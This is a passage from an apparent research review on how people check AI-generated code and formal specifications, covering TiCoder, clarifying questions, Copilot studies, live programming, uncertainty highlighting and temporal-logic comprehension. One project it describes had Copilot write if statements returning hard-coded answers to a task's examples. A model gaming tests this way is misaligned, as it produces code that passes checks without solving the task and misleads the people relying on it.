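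| Average | No tests | Approving or rejecting tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

Approving or rejecting tests roughly doubled the rate of correct judgements, a statistically significant gain. Supplying outputs also raised the rate, but not significantly. People reported significantly less cognitive load (mental effort and strain) with both TiCoder versions. The differences in time were not significant, so the questions didn't noticeably slow people down.

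These averages come from only 15 results per assistant. The shorter list also made the task easier, but that can't explain much of the gain, because guessing among the suggestions would have given a one-in-five chance without tests and at best a one-in-three chance with them. Fakhoury and colleagues think the tests also gave people something concrete to reason about. One participant without tests struggled to ask what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they made up an example.

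The errors show why supplying an output is harder than approving one. One test for the missing-number task used the list [1,2,4,6]. The task said to count from 0, so the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. On the underscore task, everyone rejected both proposed outputs, which were wrong, but those mistakes were easier to spot.

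### Simulated users and older models

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on more tasks by replacing the user's answers with correct ones from a reference solution. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct for four of the seven models, on 427 short Python tasks. All of these models are now several generations old.

| Model | No questions | One test judged | Five tests judged | Five tests, with outputs supplied |
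|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 15% | 29% | 54% | 67% |
| code-davinci-002 | 48% | 68% | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62% | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| GPT-4-32k | 67% | 82% | 84% | 86% |

For the GPT models, most of the improvement came from the first question. Putting all of a task's validation tests in the prompt raised GPT-4-32k's score to 81%, and answering one question raised it slightly more. A model can still generate programs that fail a test in its prompt, but TiCoder runs the test and removes those programs.

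Fakhoury and colleagues report an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions, a figure that *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats. But the scores they list for all seven models on two benchmarks show an average gain of only about 34 points, even with the more informative version of the tool. The stronger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models gained only 16 to 22 points. A current model would start higher on tasks this simple, so these figures are a poor guide to how much it would gain. They do show that a correct program was often already among the candidates, and that the tool needed answers to its questions to identify it.

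### When the right program is not a candidate

A tool can use the user's answers only to choose among the programs it has generated. For about 13% of the tasks in the table, none of the 100 programs GPT-4-32k suggested was correct, so no answers could have led the tool to a correct one.

The user may get no warning of this. Suppose the shop owner meant customers who had spent over $100 in total that month, rather than single orders over $100. None of the eight candidates checks a customer's monthly total, but every combination of yes and no answers to the three questions fits exactly one of them, so the tool will finish normally and return a wrong program. If every candidate shares a misreading, they give the same outputs and the tool finds nothing to ask. Agreement between candidates is therefore weak evidence that they match what the user wants, especially if they come from one model.

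Chan and Cotterell measured how often the loop fails with six small open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to work out 1,114 hidden Python functions from examples, with an automatic oracle that answered every question correctly. Choosing questions by entropy raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over letting the model choose its own, though it lowered accuracy for one of the six models. The best accuracy was only 41.5%. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of runs settled on a wrong program, and in 13% to 49% no sampled program fitted the examples.

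Many of the wrong results came from the models' overconfidence. The loop stopped once a group of programs with matching behaviour had more than half the probability, but the models often assigned that much to a wrong group from the start. A stronger model should propose the right program more often, but the loop would still stop too early if the model's probabilities were unreliable.

A tool can also stop too early because it has a limited list of inputs to ask about. If the list has no order of exactly $100, the tool can't tell "over $100" from "$100 or more" and will pick one arbitrarily. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that two earlier tools with fixed lists returned the right program in only 76% to 78% of table and JSON tasks, even though every question was answered correctly and the right program was always among the candidates.

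### When the user answers wrongly

In the basic loop, one wrong answer permanently discards the intended program. If a person has a 10% chance of getting each answer wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting three answers right is about 73% (0.9³), and the chance of getting five right is about 59%. Asking more questions narrows down the candidates but also makes discarding the right one more likely.

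Real errors probably aren't independent. ISQL's ten users got 93% of their answers right. If their errors were independent, each user would have had about a 52% chance of getting all nine answers right, so about five of the ten would have done so. Instead seven did, and the other three made all the mistakes. For most users the risk may be lower than the simple calculation suggests, but a user who has misunderstood the task may get several answers wrong.

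Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let people skip a question, and Bastani and colleagues suggest letting them go back and change an answer. A tool could also lower the probability of candidates that contradict an answer instead of removing them. With eight equally likely candidates, an even split and a 10% error rate, the probability of each candidate that fits the answer would rise from 12.5% to 22.5%, and that of each of the others would fall to 2.5%. If the answer was wrong, later answers could then raise the right program's probability again, but the tool would need to ask more questions. Chan and Cotterell's method assumes perfect answers, and they mention noisy users as a possible extension.

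### Making questions easier to answer

The input that best separates the candidate programs may be hard for a person to judge. Barnaby and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. A crowded photo separates the candidates well, but she would have to label every face in it.

The tool Socrates describes a situation and offers up to four possible behaviours. For a table with several rows per user, it might ask whether the result should have one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. To build a question, Socrates looks for a condition under which many pairs of candidate programs behave differently, groups the candidates by what they do under that condition, and finds a short description that sets each group apart. Questions score higher when the groups are similar in size and lower when the wording is complicated.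 A language model then puts the logical formulas into English.

The researchers tested the questions on 18 computer science students. Each student answered questions from Socrates and from an older tool, which asked for the right output on a specific input.

| Type of task | Multiple choice: right answers | Supplying outputs: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Restructuring JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% |
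| Editing images | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Searching images | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The overall difference was statistically significant. If errors were independent, people would get three answers in a row right 69% of the time with multiple choice and 26% of the time when they supplied the outputs themselves. Response times were similar except on the table tasks, where multiple choice saved 38 seconds per question because people didn't have to type out a table.

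Some of this advantage comes from the format, since a person can guess the right answer from four options but is unlikely to guess a whole table. The participants were also programmers working from a written task description. A domain expert would have to answer from their own idea of the task, though a question about rows per user may suit them better than one about code.

### Clarifying questions in plain language

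A language model can also ask what the user meant. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* cites a finding that older code models went ahead without asking in over 63% of ambiguous cases. It also reports that ClarifyGPT, which prompts a model to ask questions first, raised GPT-4's score on a set of short Python tasks from 71% to 81%.

In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) trained one model to detect unclear programming requests and another to write questions about them. People in their user study preferred the second model's questions to a baseline assistant's. This suggests which questions people find useful, but it doesn't show whether they can spot a wrong program afterwards.

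Sometimes the new code is clear, but how it should fit with the existing code is ambiguous. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in rules that control network traffic. If one rule allows traffic from an office and another blocks a certain type of traffic, their order decides what happens to traffic that matches both. A model can't work out the intended order from the new rule alone, so the researchers' prototype, Clarify, asks the user which behaviour they want. The researchers found rule lists with hundreds of such overlaps in a large cloud network, and tested Clarify on a small synthetic workload.

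*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six more recent models ask questions. It deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming tasks. One task asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B (25 or 7 when A = 2 and B = 3). At each turn the model could either ask one question, which the benchmark answered, or write the code.

Models score higher when they ask the important questions early. If a task has one missing detail, a model scores 1 for asking about it first and 0.63 for asking about it second. Models that wrote better code were not necessarily better at asking questions, and extra reasoning improved the code more than the questions. Performance fell sharply when a task had several missing details, as the shop owner's request does.

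Asking for clarification led to more correct programs. But even when Fang and colleagues gave the models all the right questions and answers, the models did slightly worse than with the complete original description. An answer in plain language becomes part of the prompt, and the model may misapply it, so someone still has to test the resulting program.

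## How programmers check generated code by reading and running it

Programmers can also judge a suggestion directly by reading, running and changing it. Most studies that closely observed them doing this date from 2022 to 2024, when assistants such as GitHub Copilot completed a few lines at a time and made many mistakes that current models don't. How people check code they didn't write has probably changed less since then than the generated code itself.

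### Accepting first and checking later

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, identified four main ways programmers validate a suggestion: reading it, running it, looking up documentation, and relying on the editor's automatic checks, such as a type checker, which flags data of the wrong kind. Programmers also glance at a suggestion to see whether it matches a familiar pattern. A glance may be enough for someone who already knows what code they want and is using the tool to type faster, but someone using it to find an approach has nothing to match the suggestion against.

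In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured how much of their time programmers spend checking Copilot's suggestions. They gave 21 programmers up to 20 minutes for a task with Copilot, then had them watch a recording and label each segment with one of 12 activities. Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity. Writing new functionality took 14%.

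Programmers did much of their checking after accepting a suggestion. Copilot showed suggestions in plain grey text, and some people accepted them just to see them in the editor's usual colours. It also often suggested one line at a time, so a line might call a function that Copilot hadn't written yet. People later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without a proper check, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. When Mozannar and colleagues included checks made after acceptance, the average verification time rose from about 3 seconds to 15 for suggestions whose checking people had put off, and from about 4 seconds to 7 for those they had checked before accepting.

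Acceptance rates overstate approval, because a programmer may press the Tab key only to get a better look at the code. The researchers recommend measuring how much accepted code is still there after, say, ten minutes.

### Repairing or rewriting

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) compared Copilot with IntelliSense, the editor's ordinary autocomplete. Each of 24 people, nearly all students, did one Python task with each tool, with a limit of about 20 minutes. They finished 19 of 24 tasks with Copilot and 22 of 24 with IntelliSense. Finished tasks took slightly less time with Copilot, averaging 9 minutes 18 seconds compared with 10 minutes 23 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant, yet 19 people preferred Copilot, often because it gave them somewhere to start.

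The researchers saw eight cases of over-reliance, including a participant who accepted a suggestion, saying "I guess I will take its word." When people noticed errors, twelve tried to repair the code, while seven said they would rewrite it instead. Repair could be the worse choice, as it was for one participant who had to extract the links from a web page. Copilot suggested a regular expression, which is very hard to get right for this task. A parser, which reads the page's structure, would have been better. The participant saw that the regular expression was failing but spent the whole session trying to fix it.

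Half the participants in one study found Copilot's code hard to understand or change. Barke and colleagues' participants didn't seem to have this difficulty, perhaps because they were more experienced. Only one was an undergraduate, compared with ten in the first study.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements and editor actions of 28 people, mostly students, as they looked for bugs in three Java projects that Copilot had partly written. Many read all the code first to get a general idea of it, and some then followed it step by step in their heads. To see what the code did, they mostly added print statements and ran the program, about three times as often as they used the debugger. Some gave up on repairing the code and deleted nearly all of it.

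In one project, Copilot wrote a series of `if` statements that returned hard-coded answers to the task's examples. Someone who ran only those examples could easily have missed this, but several participants noticed the unexplained numbers when they read the code.

### Knowing that a model wrote the code

Tang and colleagues told half their participants that the code came from Copilot. This group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others, and reported more effort. Both differences were statistically significant. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 hadn't realised that a model wrote the code.

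The study couldn't measure under-reliance because the researchers had chosen prompts that made Copilot produce bugs. This weakens its apparent support for labelling generated code.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers review code differently when they are told that AI wrote it. The researchers asked 32 practitioners to review Python code that people had written before Copilot's release, with some faults added. For each participant, they labelled some parts as the output of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the same code for longer when it was labelled, by up to 60% for more complex parts. However, their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers took as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. The researchers didn't score how many faults participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra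 time helped them find more.

Each label also included a made-up prompt, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as a requirement to check the code against, so they had at least a partial description of what the code was meant to do.

### What later studies change

The error rates in these studies are out of date because current models are unlikely to make mistakes like giving a lion feathers, as Copilot did in one of Tang and colleagues' projects. Newer studies focus more on what people understand and how they check code in their own jobs.

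*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java method and produced another with a chatbot. The researchers then made small changes to both methods, such as turning a plus into a minus, and asked each person to find them. On average, people found 11% more of the changes in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Generating code had saved them time, but those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the resulting code significantly less well.

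The chatbot was a fairly small open model with its reasoning mode off, and small slips in a short method are easier to define than a misread request. Still, the result suggests that people are less prepared to check a program they produced by prompting than one they wrote themselves.

In mid-2025, researchers who program, most of them at US universities, described how they had used AI for one recent task. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 of these accounts. In 52.8%, the person mentioned running the code, and in 19.4%, reading it. Only about 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% a review by someone else. These figures are minimums because they include only what people explicitly mentioned. For example, someone who reported looking at a plot must also have run the code that drew it, but may not have said so.

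People's confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the methods they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. A programmer's belief that they checked the code well is therefore weak evidence that they did.

There is still no good general theory of how professionals evaluate generated code, according to *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026). But programmers commonly run the code to check it, and much of the work on better tools is meant to make this easier.

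### Showing values beside the code

To see what happens inside a program, a programmer usually has to add print statements, run the program, and match each printed value to a line of code. In live programming, the editor runs the program on a sample input, shows the values beside each line, and updates them whenever the code changes.

Suppose a program should find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string, and choose the alphabetically first pair if there is a tie. Here is a faulty version, with the values that a live editor could show written as comments:

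```python
def dominant_pair(text):                # text   = "tatagag"
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]              # pair   = ta, at, ta, ag, ga, ag
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1

# counts = ta: 2, at: 1, ag: 2, ga: 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)  # result = "ta"
```

The result looks plausible because "ta" does appear twice. But the counts show that "ag" also appears twice, so the right answer is "ag". Someone who sees only the final output has to count the pairs themselves to find the mistake.

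For *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues built LEAP, an editor that combines this display with a coding assistant. The assistant used an older model, text-davinci-003, and listed five suggestions in a side panel. When the user previewed one, LEAP inserted it into the program and immediately showed its values, so the user could quickly compare suggestions.

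The researchers tested LEAP with 17 people, including 15 students and two professional engineers. Eight had the live display. The other nine had the same editor without it, and had to click a button to run the code and read the output in a separate panel. Everyone did two ten-minute tasks, each with a fixed set of five suggestions. One was the letter-pair task, for which all five suggestions were wrong. The other used pandas, a Python library for tables, on data about dogs of three sizes. Participants had to fill in missing values with the average for each size and then calculate statistics. Two of the five suggestions for this task were correct.

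| Outcome | Live values (8 people) | No live values (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs: submitted a correct program | 4 | 4 |
| Letter pairs: found the fault but ran out of time to fix it | 4 | 2 |
| Letter pairs: submitted a wrong program | 0 | 3 |
| Dog statistics: submitted a correct program | 8 | 6 |
| Dog statistics: ran out of time while still judging suggestions | 0 | 3 |

Ferdowsi and colleagues count the three wrong submissions as over-reliance and the three unfinished judgements as under-reliance, though running out of time isn't quite the same as rejecting good code. All six failures were in the group without live values, but the difference was not significant for either task (p = 0.206 for each). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. A difference that large would arise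 by chance about 3% of the time, but this count combines two opposite kinds of failure. The result is promising, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

### Where the live display helped

The display clearly made the dog task easier. People who had it reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. They spent 14% of their time in the panel of suggestions, compared with 30% for those without it. Participants said they learned little from reading unfamiliar pandas calls but could see from the values what the calls did. They assumed that the program had to work only on the table in front of them, so a correct result on that table was enough.

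On the letter-pair task, the display of live values helped people find the fault but not fix it. Five of the eight people with the display noticed the tie in the intermediate counts, compared with only one person without it. All eight then had to fix the program, and half ran out of time, so they reported no less cognitive load than the other group. Three people in the other group didn't do that work because they thought they had finished, and they submitted wrong programs.

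The participants also did one longer task, using prompts they wrote themselves. For those who had to draw a chart, the display made almost no difference to how long they spent in the suggestions panel. The chart already showed what each line of code did.

A live display can mislead because it shows values only for the inputs that someone tries. In the letter-pair task, the researchers had supplied a string with a tie. If the string in the example above were "tatatag", the counts would be 3, 2 and 1, with no tie, and every value on the screen would be correct. A tool that looks for distinguishing inputs, as TiCoder does, could suggest a string with a tie, but LEAP leaves the choice of inputs to the user. LEAP also needs a complete program that runs, and a large program can produce more values than anyone will read.

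### Highlighting doubtful code

Another way to help programmers is to direct their attention to the parts of the code most likely to be wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing those parts.

The first uses the model's probabilities. A language model writes code in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers highlighted every token with a probability below 0.694. The probability reflects how many plausible alternatives there were, which isn't the same as the chance of an error. If `total`, `sum` and `result` would work equally well as a variable name, the model may give each a probability of about a third, and the editor then highlights a harmless name. If the model gives 95% to `<` where the program needs `<=`, the editor doesn't highlight the mistake.

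The second method predicts what a programmer will change. The researchers had nine other people correct the same faulty programs, with six people per program, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had edited. They set the two thresholds so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

Thirty programmers at a large technology company then did three short Python tasks, each with a different version of the tool and a ten-minute limit.

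| Average | No highlights | Low model probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting likely edits made people significantly faster than highlighting by model probability, and led them to add significantly less code than having no highlights did. Tests passed and cognitive load didn't differ significantly. Highlighting by model probability had no measurable benefit over no highlights, and one participant saw so many highlights that they ignored them all.

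The likely-edit highlights had an unrealistic advantage, though, because the researchers had already watched people fix these exact programs. The trial shows that good highlights can save time, but not that a tool can produce them for code nobody has corrected yet. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) addresses that problem by estimating how likely each line or token is to need repair. The estimates are meant to be calibrated, so about 30% of the lines given a 30% chance of needing repair should need it.

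Even accurate highlights can lead people to stop checking too soon. In one task, a program for converting numbers to base 7 added an unnecessary "0" to every result. The likely-edit highlights marked exactly that character. Deleting it made the program pass all the unit tests, but the program still failed on an edge case they didn't cover. Three of the nine people with these highlights submitted a program with that error, about the same share as in the other groups. But they submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with probability highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

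Highlights also can't mark code that isn't there, such as a missing check for an empty list. Every program in this trial was faulty, so the trial couldn't measure under-reliance.

Several participants said they couldn't tell from a highlight what to do. *HiLDe* (2025) tries to solve this by offering the programmer alternatives that the model might have written for the uncertain parts of the code.

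### Explaining code in words

Programmers can also check code by asking the model what its code does, but few seem to. Only 2.8% of the researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' study mentioned doing this. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants had Copilot write comments on individual lines to help them find bugs.

The model predicts an explanation from the text it has, which may include the original request as well as the code, whereas live values come from running the program. If the model relies too much on the request, it will describe what the user wanted even if the code does something else. One of LEAP's suggestions for the letter-pair task began with a comment that wrongly described it as resolving ties alphabetically. A participant without live values gave the comments as a key reason for choosing that suggestion, and submitted a wrong program.

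An accurate explanation of the program above could have exposed the fault by stating that the function returns whichever of the tied pairs appears first in the string. A user who had never thought about ties might then realise that they matter. Programmers should be wary of an explanation that merely repeats their request, because it would read the same whether the code was right or wrong.

Explanations have less experimental evidence behind them than the other aids. The closest controlled test, *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), used a language model to rewrite Python's error messages in two styles, one short and practical and the other with more reasoning. Participants found the rewritten messages more readable and less mentally demanding than the originals, but the messages didn't reliably help them fix the bugs more often, faster or in fewer attempts. An explanation of code that runs without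 an error doesn't start from a real failure, as an error message does, so it may be even easier to mistake a clear description for a correct program.

### Problems each aid can reveal

The three aids suit different kinds of problem. The table shows what each could reveal in principle, since no trial has compared them directly.

| Problem | Live values | Highlights | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
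| Wrong value on an input the user tries | Show the value and often the step that caused it | Help if they mark the faulty code | Help if they describe what the code really does |
| Fault on an input nobody has tried | Show nothing until someone tries it | May mark a doubtful condition, but not a missing one | May mention a rule the user hadn't considered |
| Wrong approach | May show repeated failures, but not a better method | Tend to encourage small repairs | Can name the method, but the user must know it's unsuitable |
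| Poor fit with the codebase | Show almost nothing | Help only if the predictions reflect that codebase | Help only if the model knows the codebase and its rules |

Live values are the best-supported way to address the first problem, at least on small programs. To address the second, the user needs either better test inputs or an accurate statement of the general rule.

The third problem is harder because an aid that makes repairs easier can keep people working on the wrong program. In Vaithilingam and colleagues' study, the participant with the regular expression already knew that the output was wrong. Live values would have made each attempt faster, and highlights might have shown which part of the expression was faulty. But the participant needed a reason to abandon the expression, such as a second suggestion that used a parser.

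Poor fit often doesn't affect the output. A participant in Tang and colleagues' study said a manager would reject Copilot's repetitive loops even if they worked. Ten of the 17 people in the LEAP study preferred suggestions that were short or readable, and Ferdowsi and colleagues acknowledge that live programming doesn't help with code quality. The trials of live values and highlights used small, self-contained tasks, so they provide little evidence about fit. Fit matters much more to people reviewing agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, because other programmers will have to maintain the code.

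## How people check formal rules and specifications

Lahiri proposes that people approve specifications instead of code. This can work only if people can tell whether a specification is right.

Researchers often assume that people can check formal rules. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that claimed people can interpret rules written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing behaviour over time. Only three cited any social science to support the claim, and none tested it on people other than their own authors.

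### Reading a rule about time

Signal temporal logic, or STL, describes how measured quantities, such as a robot's position, may change. Its operator `G` (globally) means that a condition holds at every moment in an interval, and `F` (finally) means that it holds at one moment or more. Suppose a robot on a grid has 30 steps to reach a flag at column 8, row 2, and loses if it comes within one space of an opponent who stands still. Its designers give it this rule, where x is the column and y is the row:

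```
F[0,30](x = 8 and y = 2)  and  G[0,30](y < 4)
```

The rule requires the robot to be at the flag at some point between steps 0 and 30 and to stay below row 4 throughout. The person checking it has to decide whether every path that obeys the rule wins. If the opponent stands at column 5, row 8, every such path wins. If the opponent stands at column 5, row 4, a path along row 2 wins, but a path along row 3 passes right beside the opponent and loses, so the rule is unsafe even though it allows many winning paths.

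A small change to a formula can also change its meaning. If the first part were `F[0,30](x = 8) and F[0,30](y = 2)`, the robot could satisfy it by visiting column 8 at step 10 and row 2 at step 20, without reaching the flag.

### Telling safe rules from unsafe ones

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave 62 people a similar task based on a game of capture the flag. Thirteen of them were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. After a tutorial and some practice, each person judged 30 combinations of a rule and a starting map. They could answer that the rule always led to a win, that it could lead to a loss, or that no plan could satisfy it.

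Participants' mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20%. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the rules in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the average participant.

Participants tended to approve rules even when they could lead to a loss, so they were right more often than wrong only when the rule was valid. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning path. In practice, wrongly approving a rule is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets an unsafe rule through.

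Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly correlated with a higher score (0.28). People who had it were very confident, and they were just as confident when they were wrong.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. The size of the rule, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules were equivalent to no more than a paragraph of text, much shorter than those in any real system. The hard part seems to be thinking through everything a rule allows.

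The preference for English is also a reason to be careful with studies that ask people how clear a specification is. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated model-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand a program and for capturing what it should do. These ratings measure how well people feel they understand, and the experts in the capture-the-flag experiment felt they understood just as well when they were wrong.

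The game was new to everyone, and even experts rarely check rules by hand in this way. Siu and colleagues therefore don't treat 45% as an estimate of how well people would check real robots.

### Asking people to show their work

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tested whether it would help to use active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. Participants had to draw paths for the robot before answering. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a rule to call it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it to call it invalid.

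Each person judged ten rules, each 43 to 97 symbols long. One group drew no paths, another drew paths without feedback, and a third drew paths with software that rejected any path that broke the rule. The accuracy and time figures exclude people the researchers judged to have given up, mostly based on how little time they spent.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paths | 62% ± 13% | 20 min | 4 of 17 |
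| Paths without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 min | 3 of 18 |
| Paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 min | 1 of 16 |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. This doesn't show that people did better than in the earlier experiment, because there were only two possible answers this time and guessing would give 50%. All three groups beat guessing, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Drawing paths took about twice as long. People were about as accurate on invalid rules as on valid ones, so the bias towards approval didn't appear here.

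The paths help to explain why drawing them didn't improve accuracy. Among people without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were meant to illustrate. When a rule was invalid, people who answered wrongly had drawn paths that obeyed it more often than people who answered correctly. Someone could draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule and wrongly conclude that it was safe, or draw a losing path that broke the rule and be right by luck.

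A rule is unsafe if even one path that obeys it loses, so finding three winning paths doesn't prove that the rule is safe. One participant understood this and looked for a losing path, explaining, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such paths, or having software find the paths and show them to people.

### Misconceptions that experts share

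People also misread individual operators. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a sequence of states instead of measured quantities. LTL has `G` and `F` without time limits, `X` for "in the next state", and `U` for "until". The project began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist introduce LTL in a talk and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

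Some of the misconceptions they found are easy to see with a panel of coloured lights:

| Formula | Common misreading | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| `red → F(blue)` | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | If red is on in the first state, blue is on then or later |
| `red U green` | Red stays on until green comes on, but green may never come on | Green must come on eventually |
| `red U green` | Red must go off when green comes on | Red may stay on |
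| `F(G(red))` | Once red comes on, it stays on | Red may flicker before it stays on |

The rule in the top row needs a `G` ("always") around it, as in `G(red → F(blue))`, to apply at every moment. Leaving out the `G` was the most common mistake when people wrote formulas.

Greenman and colleagues tested two classes of students, with 57 and 11 participants, and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When translating formulas into English, the two classes were wrong 23% and 24% of the time and the researchers 15%. When translating English into formulas, both classes were wrong 47% of the time and the researchers 28%. People did better when they only had to say whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula. Of 728 such judgements, 82 (11%) showed evidence of a misconception, though a person can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly.

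Many of the mistakes may come from English itself. "The door will open when you approach" can describe one occasion or a habit, and only the habit needs a `G`. In "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset", "and" means "and then", but in logic it doesn't specify order. Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, reviewed the wrong formulas that Greenman and colleagues had collected from the researchers and the smaller class. Habits and implied order could explain 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. One person classified all the mistakes, and some of them may have been simple slips.

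Gordon expects language models to make similar mistakes, since they also handle implied time in English poorly. If a model translates "whenever red is on" as `red → F(blue)`, a reviewer who makes the same mistake when reading the formula will approve it.

### Showing cases instead of formulas

PICK, a tool from Brown University, lets the user judge concrete cases without reading formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. The user describes a rule in English, a language model writes several candidate formulas, and PICK looks for inputs on which the candidates disagree, called distinguishing inputs.

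Prasad and colleagues think that users will still need to make such judgements as models improve. A user who asks for a pattern that matches the countries of North America may or may not want to include the Caribbean, and even a better model can't infer which from the request alone.

The method works for languages in which software can do three things:

- combine two formulas and negate either one
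- decide whether two formulas always agree
- generate examples that a given formula accepts

Regular expressions and LTL meet these conditions. Access-control policies also meet them if the software limits how many people and files it considers. Python doesn't, because no procedure can decide in every case whether two Python programs behave the same way.

The cases must also be small enough for a person to judge. This is one reason PICK leaves out the database language SQL, where the user may have to check a query's result against whole tables. A request under an access policy, by contrast, stays short even when the policy is long.

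PICK finds its cases by set difference. If L(A) is the set of all strings that pattern A accepts, then L(A) \ L(B) contains those that A accepts and B doesn't. Here are two patterns for variable names:

```
A:  [A-Za-z][0-9A-Za-z]*     a letter, then letters or digits
B:  [A-Z_a-z]\w*             the same, but underscores are allowed anywhere
```

B accepts everything that A accepts, and also strings such as `_x` and `total_cost`. PICK would show one string that both accept, such as `x1`, and one that only B accepts, such as `_x`. If each pattern accepted something that the other didn't, PICK would show one string that only A accepts and one that only B accepts. With more than two candidates, it looks for strings that some candidates accept and others reject, but it spends only about a second searching, so it may not find the best ones.

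A case that separates the candidate patterns well can still mean little to the user. For example, the date `10-10-2012` may distinguish two patterns without showing whether the day or the month comes first. PICK therefore also prompts the language model for cases, which might include `22-04-2012`, where 22 can only be the day.

### How the votes work

The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it "unsure", which changes nothing. Each of the other answers counts as a vote on every candidate:

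- If the user accepts a case, every candidate that accepts it gets an upvote, and every other candidate gets a downvote.
- If the user rejects a case, every candidate that accepts it gets a downvote, and the others get nothing.
- Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and the last one left needs at least one upvote to win.

When a user rejects a string, PICK gives no upvotes to the candidates that don't match it, because otherwise a candidate could win just by not matching strings the user disliked. PICK requires two downvotes to eliminate a candidate, so that a single mistake by the user doesn't eliminate the right one. In early pilots one downvote was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. PICK lowers the requirement when patterns differ on only one string, as `a*` and `a+` do on the empty string.

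Prasad and colleagues give an example in which a user wants a pattern for Unix file paths and the model writes four, R1 to R4. The table shows each pattern's upvotes and downvotes after each answer.

| Round | Path | Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/a/a` | Accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| 1 | `../a/` | Accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | 0 up, 2 down (out) | 2 up, 0 down |
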